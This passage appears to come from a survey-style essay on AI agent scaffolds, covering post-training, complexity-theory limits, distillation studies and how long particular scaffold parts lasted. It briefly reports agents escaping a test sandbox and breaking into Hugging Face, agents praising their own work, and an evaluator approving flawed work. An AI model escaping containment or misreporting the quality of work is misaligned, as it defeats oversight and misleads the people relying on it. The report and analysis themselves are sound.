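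Scaffolds can speed up this kind of training. QuestA, an earlier method, puts half of a reference solution into the training prompt for hard mathematics problems and later cuts this to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues let the teacher choose how much of the solution to include for each problem. Their student saw no part of the solutions at evaluation, yet it passed QuestA's reported accuracy in about a third as many training steps. Its average accuracy was at most 2.0 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone, a much smaller gain than on household tasks.

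Developers train models to code by rewarding whole sessions in which the model reads files, runs commands and fixes errors. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained copies of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in three scaffolds with the same 2,699 tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The gap between the best and worst scaffold narrowed from 6.8 to 3.8 points.

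Those final figures are the peak scores of each training run, so they probably overstate the gains a little. Each copy also took the test in the scaffold it had trained in, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from coding sessions, but not that it no longer needs the scaffold. *LEGO-RL* assumes that a gain in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

### The DeepSeek V4 comparison

Comparing releases of the same model that differ mainly in their post-training shows more directly what this training does. In their machine-learning engineering ablation, Brilliantov and colleagues compared the preview and final releases of DeepSeek V4. The preview releases did about as well through a chat interface as with a shell. The final releases did clearly better with the shell, although they gained less from it than GLM 5.2 did.

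The base models appear comparable. DeepSeek said the final version of Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, had the same architecture as the April preview and its gains came entirely from post-training (Caixin Global, *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies*, 2026). Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that developers now train models with rewards for planning, running and debugging code over many turns. This training could replace the scaffolding that used to decide what to try next, recover from failed steps and judge when a result was good enough.

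The researchers call the evidence suggestive and present the idea as a hypothesis for future work. Their comparison supports only part of it. The gain from the shell rose between the two releases, which suggests that post-training taught the model to use a shell. But if the model is absorbing the scaffold's work, the gain from an outer search program should fall, and they did not report that gain for both releases.

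There is also a problem with the Flash labels, because the paper's list of models gives the file name ending in 0731 as the preview, but DeepSeek released the final version on July 31. The Flash result is unaffected if only the list is wrong, but reversed if the researchers also swapped the labels in the experiment. The labels for the larger Pro model are consistent with NVIDIA's page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, which identifies the 0813 version as the official release.

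Outside such pairs, the effects of training are hard to separate from those of the scaffold. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on why agents improved so much around Christmas 2025. Kaiser recalled that the scaffolds, the post-training and the underlying models had all changed, and he couldn't tell which was responsible.

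### A computation that one pass cannot perform

A model that can do every step in a scaffold may still be unable to do the whole job alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple problem called reachability, which is to decide whether a map of one-way roads contains a route from one place to another.

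Suppose there are five places, A to E, and four roads: A to B, A to C, C to D, and D to E. The model only answers questions of the form "Is there a road from X to Y?", which it can look up in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of every place it has reached so far (the visited set) and a list of the places it reached in the latest round (the frontier). In each round, the scaffold queries the model about roads from the frontier to places it hasn't visited.

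| Round | Frontier | Not yet visited | Questions asked | Roads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E | 4 | A to B, A to C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E | 4 | C to D |
| 3 | D | E | 1 | D to E |

After nine questions, E is in the visited set, so a route from A exists. If a round had found no new places before the search reached E, no route would exist. Programmers call this procedure breadth-first search. On a larger map it takes more rounds, but each question is still a single lookup.

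A model that has to answer the whole question at once has no such rounds. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a great deal of work in parallel, but the number of consecutive steps stays the same however long the route is. Gai and colleagues make this precise with three classes of problem from complexity theory:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Looking up one road is in this class.
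- TC⁰ also allows gates that count, for example to detect whether most of their inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰.
- NL contains the problems that a program can solve with very little memory, growing only with the logarithm of the input length, if it may guess each next step and some sequence of guesses leads to a yes exactly when the answer is yes. For reachability, it only has to remember where it is and guess which road to take.

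Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, since a simple AC⁰ circuit can turn any other problem in the class into a reachability problem. If TC⁰ circuits could solve reachability, they could therefore solve every problem in NL.

The theorem assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which complexity theorists widely believe but Gai and colleagues do not prove. It has two parts. On a map with N places, the scaffold always finds the right answer using at most N² lookups and memory proportional to N. But no model limited to TC⁰ can solve reachability on every map, even if it first writes a short chain of thought (at most c × log₂(n + 1) tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is any fixed number).

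A chain that short doesn't help because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to test them all in parallel and pick the valid one, which adds only two layers. For example, with c = 1, an input of 1,023 symbols and two possible tokens, the chain has 10 tokens, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) makes this argument and also shows that a transformer can solve reachability if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

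A long chain of thought removes the limit because the model can write the frontier and the visited set into its reasoning and read them back later, as the scaffold does with its lists. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), models with a polynomial number of reasoning steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. Breadth-first search is such a program. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a related problem that a single long chain can solve but that, under a similar assumption, a majority vote over polynomially many short chains cannot.

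### Students that copy a scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tested how much of a scaffold's gain a model can learn in practice. In each experiment, a student model learns to imitate the transcripts of a teacher model that works inside a scaffold. The student then works alone.

The most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off, on competition mathematics. The scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. At the bottom, the model writes independent solutions, and at each level above, it reads several solutions and writes a new one. The largest tree has four branches at each of three levels, so it needs 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

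With those 85 calls, the teacher reached 43.6% accuracy. The original model scored about 31% in a single attempt, and students of the same size levelled off near 36%, so training transferred roughly two-fifths of the gain. These students recovered most of the gain from small trees, but larger trees improved the teacher without improving the student. Training more of the student's weights helped little, but a larger student, with 4 billion weights, surpassed the teacher.

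The larger model presumably also started from a higher score, so it may have outscored the teacher partly through ability it already had. As with o1-preview and Medprompt, a stronger model's win over a weaker model with a scaffold doesn't show that the scaffold is obsolete.

In smaller experiments, the researchers trained tiny transformers, with about 680,000 weights, to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and to write correctly nested brackets. Students the same size as their teachers performed well below them, even with 20 times as many transcripts. On Sokoban, larger students overtook a scaffold that backtracks from bad moves. They also narrowed the gap with a scaffold that uses A*, a more systematic search, from 65 to 13 points, but none caught up.

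Students also did better with a simpler scaffold. On the brackets task, one scaffold deletes the last four tokens after a mistake and lets the model try again. The original model scored 94.7%, the scaffold with a perfect checker scored 99.6%, and the best same-size student scored 97.0%. When the researchers changed how often each type of bracket appeared, the student scored at most 68.0%, while the teacher scored 87.3%. Part of a teacher's advantage may come from its checker, which the student doesn't have when it works alone.

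A third task was to simplify arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps. Models that had learned to write only the first few steps did badly without the scaffold. Accuracy jumped when models wrote 19 steps instead of 18, and those that wrote 19 or 20 were as accurate as the scaffold.

Some transcripts are too long to learn from. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for writing proofs, gained clearly from the tree scaffold only when the scaffold used 40 calls. Those runs produced about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the 262,000 that the model can read at once, so the researchers did not train a student model on them.

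### Why the theorem does not protect a particular scaffold

The theorem shows that some scaffolds can do things that a model in a certain class can't learn to do alone. This doesn't mean that any existing scaffold will keep its gain when a new model arrives. Newer models are usually larger or reason for longer, and either change can be enough for them to outperform a particular teacher. The theorem also concerns maps of unlimited size, and a model may handle every map its users have. A model with a shell can also write and run a short breadth-first search program.

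The theorem also doesn't fully explain the experiments. It covers students that write short chains of thought, but the students in the mathematics and puzzle experiments wrote out long records of the teacher's work. These students may have been too small for the task, as Gai and colleagues argue, or imitation may have failed to teach them a computation they could have represented. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also notes that training may not find a computation even if a transformer can represent it. Gai and colleagues trained students only by imitation, so reinforcement learning might have produced a different result.

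In a more practical setting, a student model did match its scaffold without becoming larger. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed specialised scaffolds for spreadsheet work, tasks across simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could produce a given molecule. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. A second agent read each action the student proposed and corrected it where the specialised scaffold's guidance called for a change, using only commands available in the shell. The student then learned from the corrected transcripts.

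| Qwen3.5-9B | Scaffold at test time | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | minimal | 23.3% |
| Before training | specialised | 41.7% |
| After training | minimal | 44.3% |

Training raised the score in the minimal scaffold by 21.0 points, more than the 18.4 points the specialised scaffold had added. It also cut tokens per task by 27% to 86%. The scaffold's guidance mattered. In a controlled comparison, the full method reached 30%, while alternatives such as copying a stronger model's runs or correcting the student without the guidance reached only 3% to 15%.

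The results probably differ from Gai and colleagues' because the students had to learn different things. Ye and colleagues' student still had a loop and a shell, so it could work over many turns and run programs for exact calculations. Much of what it learned was know-how, such as verifying a spreadsheet before finishing. Gai and colleagues' students had no tools and had to reproduce an entire search in a single response.

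It is less clear how well the behaviour a model absorbs from one scaffold carries over to others. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which training a model across several scaffolds did not improve its results in a minimal scaffold that was not used in training. They tested their own student model in the same minimal scaffold they had trained it in.

### Which parts training can replace

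Ye and colleagues removed the specialised scaffold but kept the shell, and other researchers make a similar distinction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, identify three places where an agent can keep what it has learned: the model's weights, reusable items such as notes and tools, and the software that controls a run. *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* (2026) turns team workflows into instructions for a single agent. Its method keeps the tools and factual knowledge that have passed validation, removes coordination between agents, and uses a rule tuned on development data to decide whether to keep the original sequence of steps.

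Most parts of a scaffold combine a skill, which training can teach, with something that has to stay outside the model.

| Part of the scaffold | What training can teach | What stays outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Method and planning | how to divide a task and choose the next step | little, unless the task needs more computation than the model can do alone |
| Self-checking | how to reread work, write tests and run them | a test that doesn't share the model's mistakes |
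| Tools | when and how to use them | the tools themselves and their access to the outside world |
| Private data | how to search for it | the data and its latest changes |
| Stored state | what is worth writing down | the notes themselves |
| Permissions | when to ask before acting | a block that works even if the model doesn't ask |

A model can learn arithmetic well enough to need a calculator less often, but it still needs access to a bank account to report today's balance. A company could train a model on its private documents, but the model would be out of date after the next edit. It would also be hard to stop the model from revealing a document to an employee who isn't allowed to read it.

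A model can also take over part of a scaffold's work of storing state. Within a session, software that summarises earlier work is less necessary if the model can read a very long prompt. Brilliantov and colleagues cut GLM 5.2's context limit from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten competitions, which forced the software to summarise each session 9.5 times on average. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but the intervals overlapped, so the lower limit may have made no difference. But a model with fixed weights retains nothing between sessions. If it learns on Monday that a customer's database goes offline at noon, something outside the model has to store that fact for Tuesday.

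Training can make a model more careful about permissions, but permissions exist partly because the model may make mistakes. A model that wrongly deletes data once in 10,000 actions will do so about 100 times in a million, and a sandbox without access to the data prevents all of those deletions. In an article for Red Hat, a software company, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue that capabilities move into the model, while developers have to enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy in the surrounding infrastructure. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which an AI developer's agents escaped a test sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

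Independent tests matter for a similar reason. Suppose a customer's specification numbers the days of the week from zero, but the model assumes they start at one. The model's code will pass the model's own tests because both contain the same mistake. A test from the customer would catch it. Training can't replace that test, but the measured gain from using it can shrink. If such misreadings spoil 20% of an older model's runs and 2% of a newer model's, a test that lets the model correct them adds up to 20 points to the older model's success rate and only up to 2 to the newer model's.

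## How long particular scaffolds and frameworks lasted

Even after a model can do part of a scaffold's work itself, the code for that part remains until a developer notices it is no longer needed and deletes it. Developers sometimes publish and explain these deletions, so readers can estimate how long a part stayed useful. Its lifetime runs from the release of the model that made it useful to the release of the model that made it unnecessary.

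Deleting part of a scaffold is evidence of obsolescence only if that part helped an older model and no longer helps a newer one. Developers also delete parts for other reasons. A vendor may build the same function into its own product, in which case the work still happens outside the model. The part may never have helped, as with the planning instruction that lowered a small Llama model's scores in Liu's tests. Or a company may change its business, for example by concentrating on its most expensive model.

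Testing the older and newer models, each with and without the part, would distinguish these causes. If removing the part lowers the older model's score by ten points but doesn't change the newer model's, the newer model no longer needs it. If neither score falls, the part was probably never useful. If both fall by ten points, the developer removed it for some other reason. Published accounts rarely include all four results, so the maintainers' own explanations are usually the best evidence.

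### Anthropic's scaffold for building whole applications

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, wanted Claude to build complete applications without human help. He started from an earlier Anthropic scaffold in which one agent turned a specification into a list of features and a second agent built them one at a time. According to a summary on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, each new session resumed work using the feature list, a progress file and the version history.

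The earlier scaffold used context resets to counteract Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to stop too early. The software ended the session and started a new one whose prompt contained only a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. A milder remedy, compaction, summarises the older part of a session and lets the same agent continue. Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so resets became essential, although they added complexity and delay and increased token use.

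The habit largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, so the resets were essential for about two months. Osmani attributed the change to the later Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also dates it to Opus 4.5 and calls the leftover resets "dead weight". Anthropic had published the earlier scaffold on 26 November 2025, and anyone who copied it for the new Opus probably copied resets the model barely needed.

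Compaction has lasted and seems to have become more useful. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic attributes this to newer models being better at choosing what to remember. But it gives no scores without compaction, so some of the rise may come from better searching.

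Rajasekaran's new scaffold had three agents:

- A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
- A generator wrote the application in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification.
- An evaluator operated the running application through a browser, as a user would, and failed any sprint that fell below a fixed threshold on any of its criteria.

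Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. Rajasekaran separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work. The evaluator still needed several rounds of prompt changes, because in early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

He asked the scaffold and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program that makes retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked reasonable, but the games did not respond to input. The full scaffold took six hours and cost $200. Its planner had specified 16 features in ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint contained 27 criteria. The resulting games were playable, though a character could sink into a platform it had jumped onto.

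The comparison shows that the scaffold was worth having for this request, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the scaffold's design. The same $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, and one of those might have produced a working game.

Rajasekaran then tried to make the scaffold cheaper. He first cut it back radically and added some new ideas at the same time. The results got worse, and he could not tell which of the missing components had mattered. He switched to removing one component at a time and checking the effect on the finished application. This method can still miss the importance of components that do the same job. If two checks catch the same bugs, removing either one looks harmless, but removing both lets the bugs through.

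Rajasekaran built the sprints for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while this work was under way. He then removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. He published his account on 24 March 2026, so the sprints lasted at most about four months. Building one feature at a time goes back to the Sonnet 4.5 scaffold, so that practice would be at most six months old.

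The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started building before writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features. Part of the planner's value may be that its prompt told it to be ambitious, a preference missing from the user's short request.

The evaluator also stayed, but it now judged the whole application after each round of building instead of judging every sprint. With Opus 4.5, most of the work was near the limit of what the generator could do reliably, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, more of the work was well within that limit, and checking those parts added cost without benefit, though the evaluator still helped with the hardest parts. How much the evaluator helped therefore depended on the task as well as the model, so it would be misleading to give a single date when it became obsolete.

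The revised scaffold's test was a music production program that runs in a browser. Rajasekaran published the cost of each phase.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
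| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, but they led to the second and third builds. Including those builds, checking and repair made up 43% of the total. The first evaluation found that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline, and the second found that the recording button did not record. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music.

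The model and the application changed too, so the drop from $200 to $124.70 doesn't show how much removing the sprints saved. Rajasekaran judged the results by using the programs and gives no scores. He also doesn't describe a run of Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed, so his view that the older model needed them is a judgement, though one informed by months of work.

During the same revision, Rajasekaran added prompts to help the generator build AI agents into the applications, a subject too recent for Claude's training data to cover well. The next model's training data may well cover it, so these prompts could be short-lived too.

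### Tools removed from Claude Code

Claude Code changes much faster than Anthropic's models do. Boris Cherny, who created it, told Shipper (2026) in *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* that his team adds and removes tools most weeks. Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's newest model at the time, which dates the interview to autumn 2025.

The Claude Code team recently deleted LS, a tool that listed the contents of a directory. A shell command does the same job, but Claude Code originally needed the separate tool to enforce users' rules about which directories Claude may read. By Cherny's account, LS became redundant once the team could enforce those rules in the shell, so the deletion resulted from a better permission system elsewhere in the scaffold rather than a better model.

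The reason for removing MultiEdit, a tool for making several edits to a file at once, is less certain because Anthropic did not give one. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a developer's comparison of the text visible in two versions, found that the tool's 70-line description had disappeared in September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out. The developer plausibly suggests that the new model no longer needed a batch tool because it was more willing to run several operations in parallel.

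The same release added a tool that lets the model run a user's saved commands, and stricter rules for git, the version-control program, including a ban on destructive commands unless the user asks for them. The tool descriptions therefore shrank only from 869 lines to 851. The developer thinks the team added the git rules in response to real incidents. If so, the team was adding protection against the model's mistakes while it removed help with editing.

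Cherny gave a clearer example of a newer model making instructions unnecessary. He had just deleted about 2,000 tokens from the system prompt because Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, didn't need them, although Opus 4.1, released that August, did. But the deleted text may have been much older than Opus 4.1, so its full lifetime is unknown.

Cherny also expected to remove plan mode, in which Claude proposes a plan and the user approves it before Claude writes any code. Newer models could already skip this step on some tasks where older models needed it, and he thought Claude would eventually infer from a request when to plan first. However, the user's approval also gives the model information about what the user wants.

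Cat Wu told Shipper that the Claude Code team builds features even if it may have to discard them within three months, and that it hopes it will have to. She also said the team prioritizes Anthropic's most powerful model over smaller ones. A part of the scaffold that has been removed from Claude Code might therefore still help someone who runs a cheaper model. In that case, the gain has ended only for the most powerful model, and Anthropic's business decision determines when the part is removed.

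### SWE-agent and Swarm

SWE-agent's special interface lasted about 15 months before its developers said that models had outgrown much of it. In spring 2024, Princeton University's *SWE-agent* credited its results to simple commands and feedback formats designed for language models. The same team released mini-SWE-agent in July 2025. Its project page, *mini-swe-agent*, says the earlier agent put a lot of emphasis on tools and special interfaces, much of which more capable models don't need.

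That figure is probably too high, because it counts the time until the team published a replacement. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 with only a shell and a text editor. Models may have needed SWE-agent's interface much less by then, well before its developers released a simpler agent.

There were also practical reasons for simplifying. Mini-SWE-agent runs each command independently, which makes it easier to sandbox, and its simple message history helps with debugging and training. The developers claim only that it works "nearly as well". Most of SWE-agent's interface became unnecessary for ordinary use, but they still recommend SWE-agent for experiments with different tools or ways of processing the history.

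OpenAI's Swarm lasted a shorter time because OpenAI replaced it with a larger library, the Agents SDK. Swarm was a small library for passing a conversation between agents. For example, a triage agent could call a function that returned a refund agent, and Swarm would then replace the first agent's instructions with the second's. OpenAI released Swarm in October 2024 and replaced it in March 2025, according to *OpenAI Agents SDK vs Swarm* (Chen, 2026).

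OpenAI's Agents SDK replaced Swarm after five months. A copy of Swarm's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/swarm* calls the SDK a "production-ready evolution" of Swarm. The SDK kept the same system of handoffs, as Chen notes, and added checks called guardrails, so Swarm's main function survived in a better-maintained scaffold. OpenAI had labelled Swarm experimental and educational from the start, so its short life is not evidence that models learned to coordinate agents by themselves.

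Hosted services can also replace a developer's scaffold. Swarm kept no state between calls, and its documentation pointed developers to OpenAI's Assistants API for stored conversations, memory management and document retrieval. Developers who switched to that API could delete their own code for all three jobs even if the model stayed the same.

AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Microsoft's AutoGen are agent frameworks that date from 2023. Developers may leave a framework because a rival is easier to use or because its maintainers stop working on it, so a drop in use doesn't by itself show that newer models made the framework unnecessary.

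### What the lifetimes can support

The table lists the parts with at least one usable date. Where the maintainers gave no starting date, it uses the earliest model known to have needed the part.

| Part | Needed from | Removable or replaced by | Months | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 2 | model caught up |
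| Sprints | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, by March 2026 | at most 4 | model caught up, without a controlled test |
| 2,000 tokens of Claude Code's prompt | Opus 4.1 or earlier | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | at least 1 | model caught up |
| SWE-agent's special interface | spring 2024 | July 2025 | about 15 | mostly model caught up |
| MultiEdit | unknown | September 2025 | unknown | unclear |
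| LS | unknown | autumn 2025 | unknown | function moved within the scaffold |
| Swarm | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 | vendor replaced it |
| Planner and evaluator | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | still useful in March 2026 | at least 4 | not removed |

These cases show that a useful part of a scaffold can become unnecessary within one or two model releases. Workarounds for a habit of one model became unnecessary fastest. A developer who writes one should probably expect to retest it in a few months.

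An average lifetime would be much harder to defend, because developers rarely announce that a part has survived. Suppose a scaffold's developers remove four of its 20 parts after an average of five months and keep the other 16 for over two years. Someone who read only the announcements would conclude that scaffold parts last five months, when 80% of them last more than four times as long. Developers still use the basic loop that ReAct described in 2022, and Claude Code is still based on the shell and text editor that Anthropic used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

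Failures are also underreported. A team usually has little reason to write about adding a component that doesn't help, or about deleting one and restoring it when quality falls. Rajasekaran's account of a failed first simplification is a useful exception. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting that its new models need less help, since that advertises the models. This makes successful removals more likely to be published than failed ones, though it doesn't make Anthropic's accounts wrong.

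The dates also depend on when somebody checked whether a part still helped. If a part stopped helping in January and its maintainers first tested it in June, its recorded lifetime is five months too long. Most of the accounts don't report scores both with and without the part, so they can't show whether its gain disappeared suddenly or shrank over several releases.

### Thirty-five releases with the model held fixed

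Scaffolds also change for reasons unrelated to new models, and a controlled study suggests that many of these changes don't raise scores. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with the same Qwen model. The researchers ran the model on their own server so that nobody could update it during the experiment. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for 3,500 runs in total.

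The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across the 35 releases and averaged 30.5%, with no significant trend (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.231). But average token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

Two changes explain much of the extra token use. The text at the start of each session, which includes the system prompt and tool descriptions, grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. Qwen Code resends the whole history to the model on every turn, so the two increases compound. Two releases a day apart both solved 26% of the tasks, but the second used 52% more tokens. It included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output. It had passed all the project's automatic tests, which check that the software runs, not how well the agent works.

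Some releases were probably better than others, even though there was no significant trend. The two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. Chance alone would then produce a gap of around 10 points between the best and worst of 35 identical releases, but the actual gap was 16 points. With only 35 releases, the data are also compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.5.

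Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that the success rate peaked early at about 39% and never recovered. But their paper also gives a rate of 39.4% for version 0.4.1, a much later release. They also found that releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks and use more tokens. The evidence that token use rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence that development achieved nothing.

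Other features of the experiment may have disadvantaged the later releases. An agent that takes more turns is more likely to hit a ten-minute limit, and Qwen Code's developers may have tuned newer versions for newer models. Many of their changes, such as translating the interface into other languages, also had purposes that SWE-bench doesn't measure. The study covers only one model and one scaffold. A stronger model might have made better use of the additions or suffered less from the longer prompts.

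The study used the same model throughout, so it can't show a scaffold becoming obsolete. It does show that a product's name is not enough to identify a scaffold, because the software changes so often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted an average of 10 releases a week for Qwen Code, 12.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 18 for OpenCode, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. At that pace, Codex could have had hundreds of releases between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 measurements that showed its lead over a terminal-only scaffold shrinking.

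## The bitter-lesson argument against building scaffolds

Some engineers conclude from this turnover that hand-built scaffolds are hardly worth writing. They usually cite an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which he wrote before the agents they apply it to existed.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most researchers, he says, work as though their computers will never get faster, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

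The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. A similar pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and that work proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched at scale and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

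In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and other features that people had chosen. Neural networks that learn their own features later replaced those programs, though Sutton notes that these networks still have a little built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

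Sutton sees the same pattern in all four fields. Built-in knowledge helps at first, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He adds that building in knowledge and scaling up computation need not conflict, but in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and because built-in knowledge complicates programs in ways that make them harder to scale.

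Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes a counterexample to the hard reading from chess itself. The program Leela started with little more than the rules of the game and played itself until it was the best in the world. Its rival Stockfish searched billions of positions but judged them by handwritten rules. Stockfish's developers then trained a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best one, added it to their search program, and overtook Leela. Stockfish was still the strongest in 2025 and could run on a phone.

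The soft reading still holds in this case, because learning replaced the human-written part of Stockfish and search did much of the remaining work. But a well-made program around a small model did beat a much larger model, which is roughly what scaffold builders hope to do.

### The argument in four premises

Zmiev applies the lesson to scaffolds in its strongest form: whatever workflow or domain knowledge someone adds on top of a model, a larger and smarter model will outdo it. Brilliantov and colleagues claim less. They say their machine-learning engineering results echo Sutton, since weaker models still benefited from hand-written workflows and a plain loop closed the gap for stronger ones. Spelled out, the argument is:

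1. Hand-built structure gives a roughly fixed benefit.
2. Models keep improving through general training.
3. Past some point, the structure adds nothing to a better model, or constrains it.
4. Scaffolds are structure of this kind.

If all four premises are true, every scaffold eventually becomes useless. A fixed benefit alone would not make a scaffold useless. A scaffold that adds 10 points to any model takes one model from 50% to 60% and a better one from 80% to 90%, so it is still worth using. The chess programs Sutton describes were alternatives, so the better one replaced the other, but a developer can use an old scaffold with a new model. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that structure stops helping.

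### Whether the benefit is fixed

Published scores suggest the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model. In the SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points. The range also shrank in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.24. But the Opus results cover only three scaffolds, compared with six for Sonnet, and having fewer scaffolds would narrow the range in any case.

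Developers can also renew the benefit by rewriting the scaffold for each model. A new model has its own faults, as *Harness Ineffectiveness and Shortcoming Discovery in Model Iteration* notes, so the new scaffold usually has something new to correct.

File editing is a good example. *Day 29｜番外篇：Harness 接下來會往哪走？* (davimperiald, 2026), a survey of this debate, reports that OpenAI's models learned to edit files by writing patches and Anthropic's by replacing one string of text with another. A model given the unfamiliar format spends more tokens on reasoning and makes more mistakes, so the coding tool Cursor gives each model the format it learned. The survey also cites a test in which the programmer Can Bölük raised Grok Code Fast's score from 6.7% to 68.3% by changing only the editing format. The low initial score suggests that the old format barely worked with that model, so this is an extreme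 case.

Better scaffolds may still bring large gains. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, but together the five solved 184, and only 52 tasks were solved by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 extra tasks as room for a better scaffold. Some of the difference is luck, because five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more tasks in total than any one run.

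### Whether general training drives the improvement

Models have kept improving. Guo and colleagues report that scores with the better-equipped version of SWE-agent rose from 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% for Opus 4. That 24-point rise is larger than the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

It is less clear that the training was general. davimperiald reports that Cursor trained its Composer 2 model in real Cursor sessions with the same tools and scaffold as the product, and the company Cognition improved the scaffold for its SWE-1.5 model and then retrained the model in it. Hand-built structure helped produce these models, so their progress can't be credited to general methods alone.

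Training also needs a measurable goal. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that Sutton's fields all have clear goals, such as winning a game or matching a transcript, while most organisations struggle to define theirs. We should therefore expect models to stop needing a scaffold for debugging sooner than one for deciding which customer complaints deserve a refund.

### Whether structure ends up constraining the model

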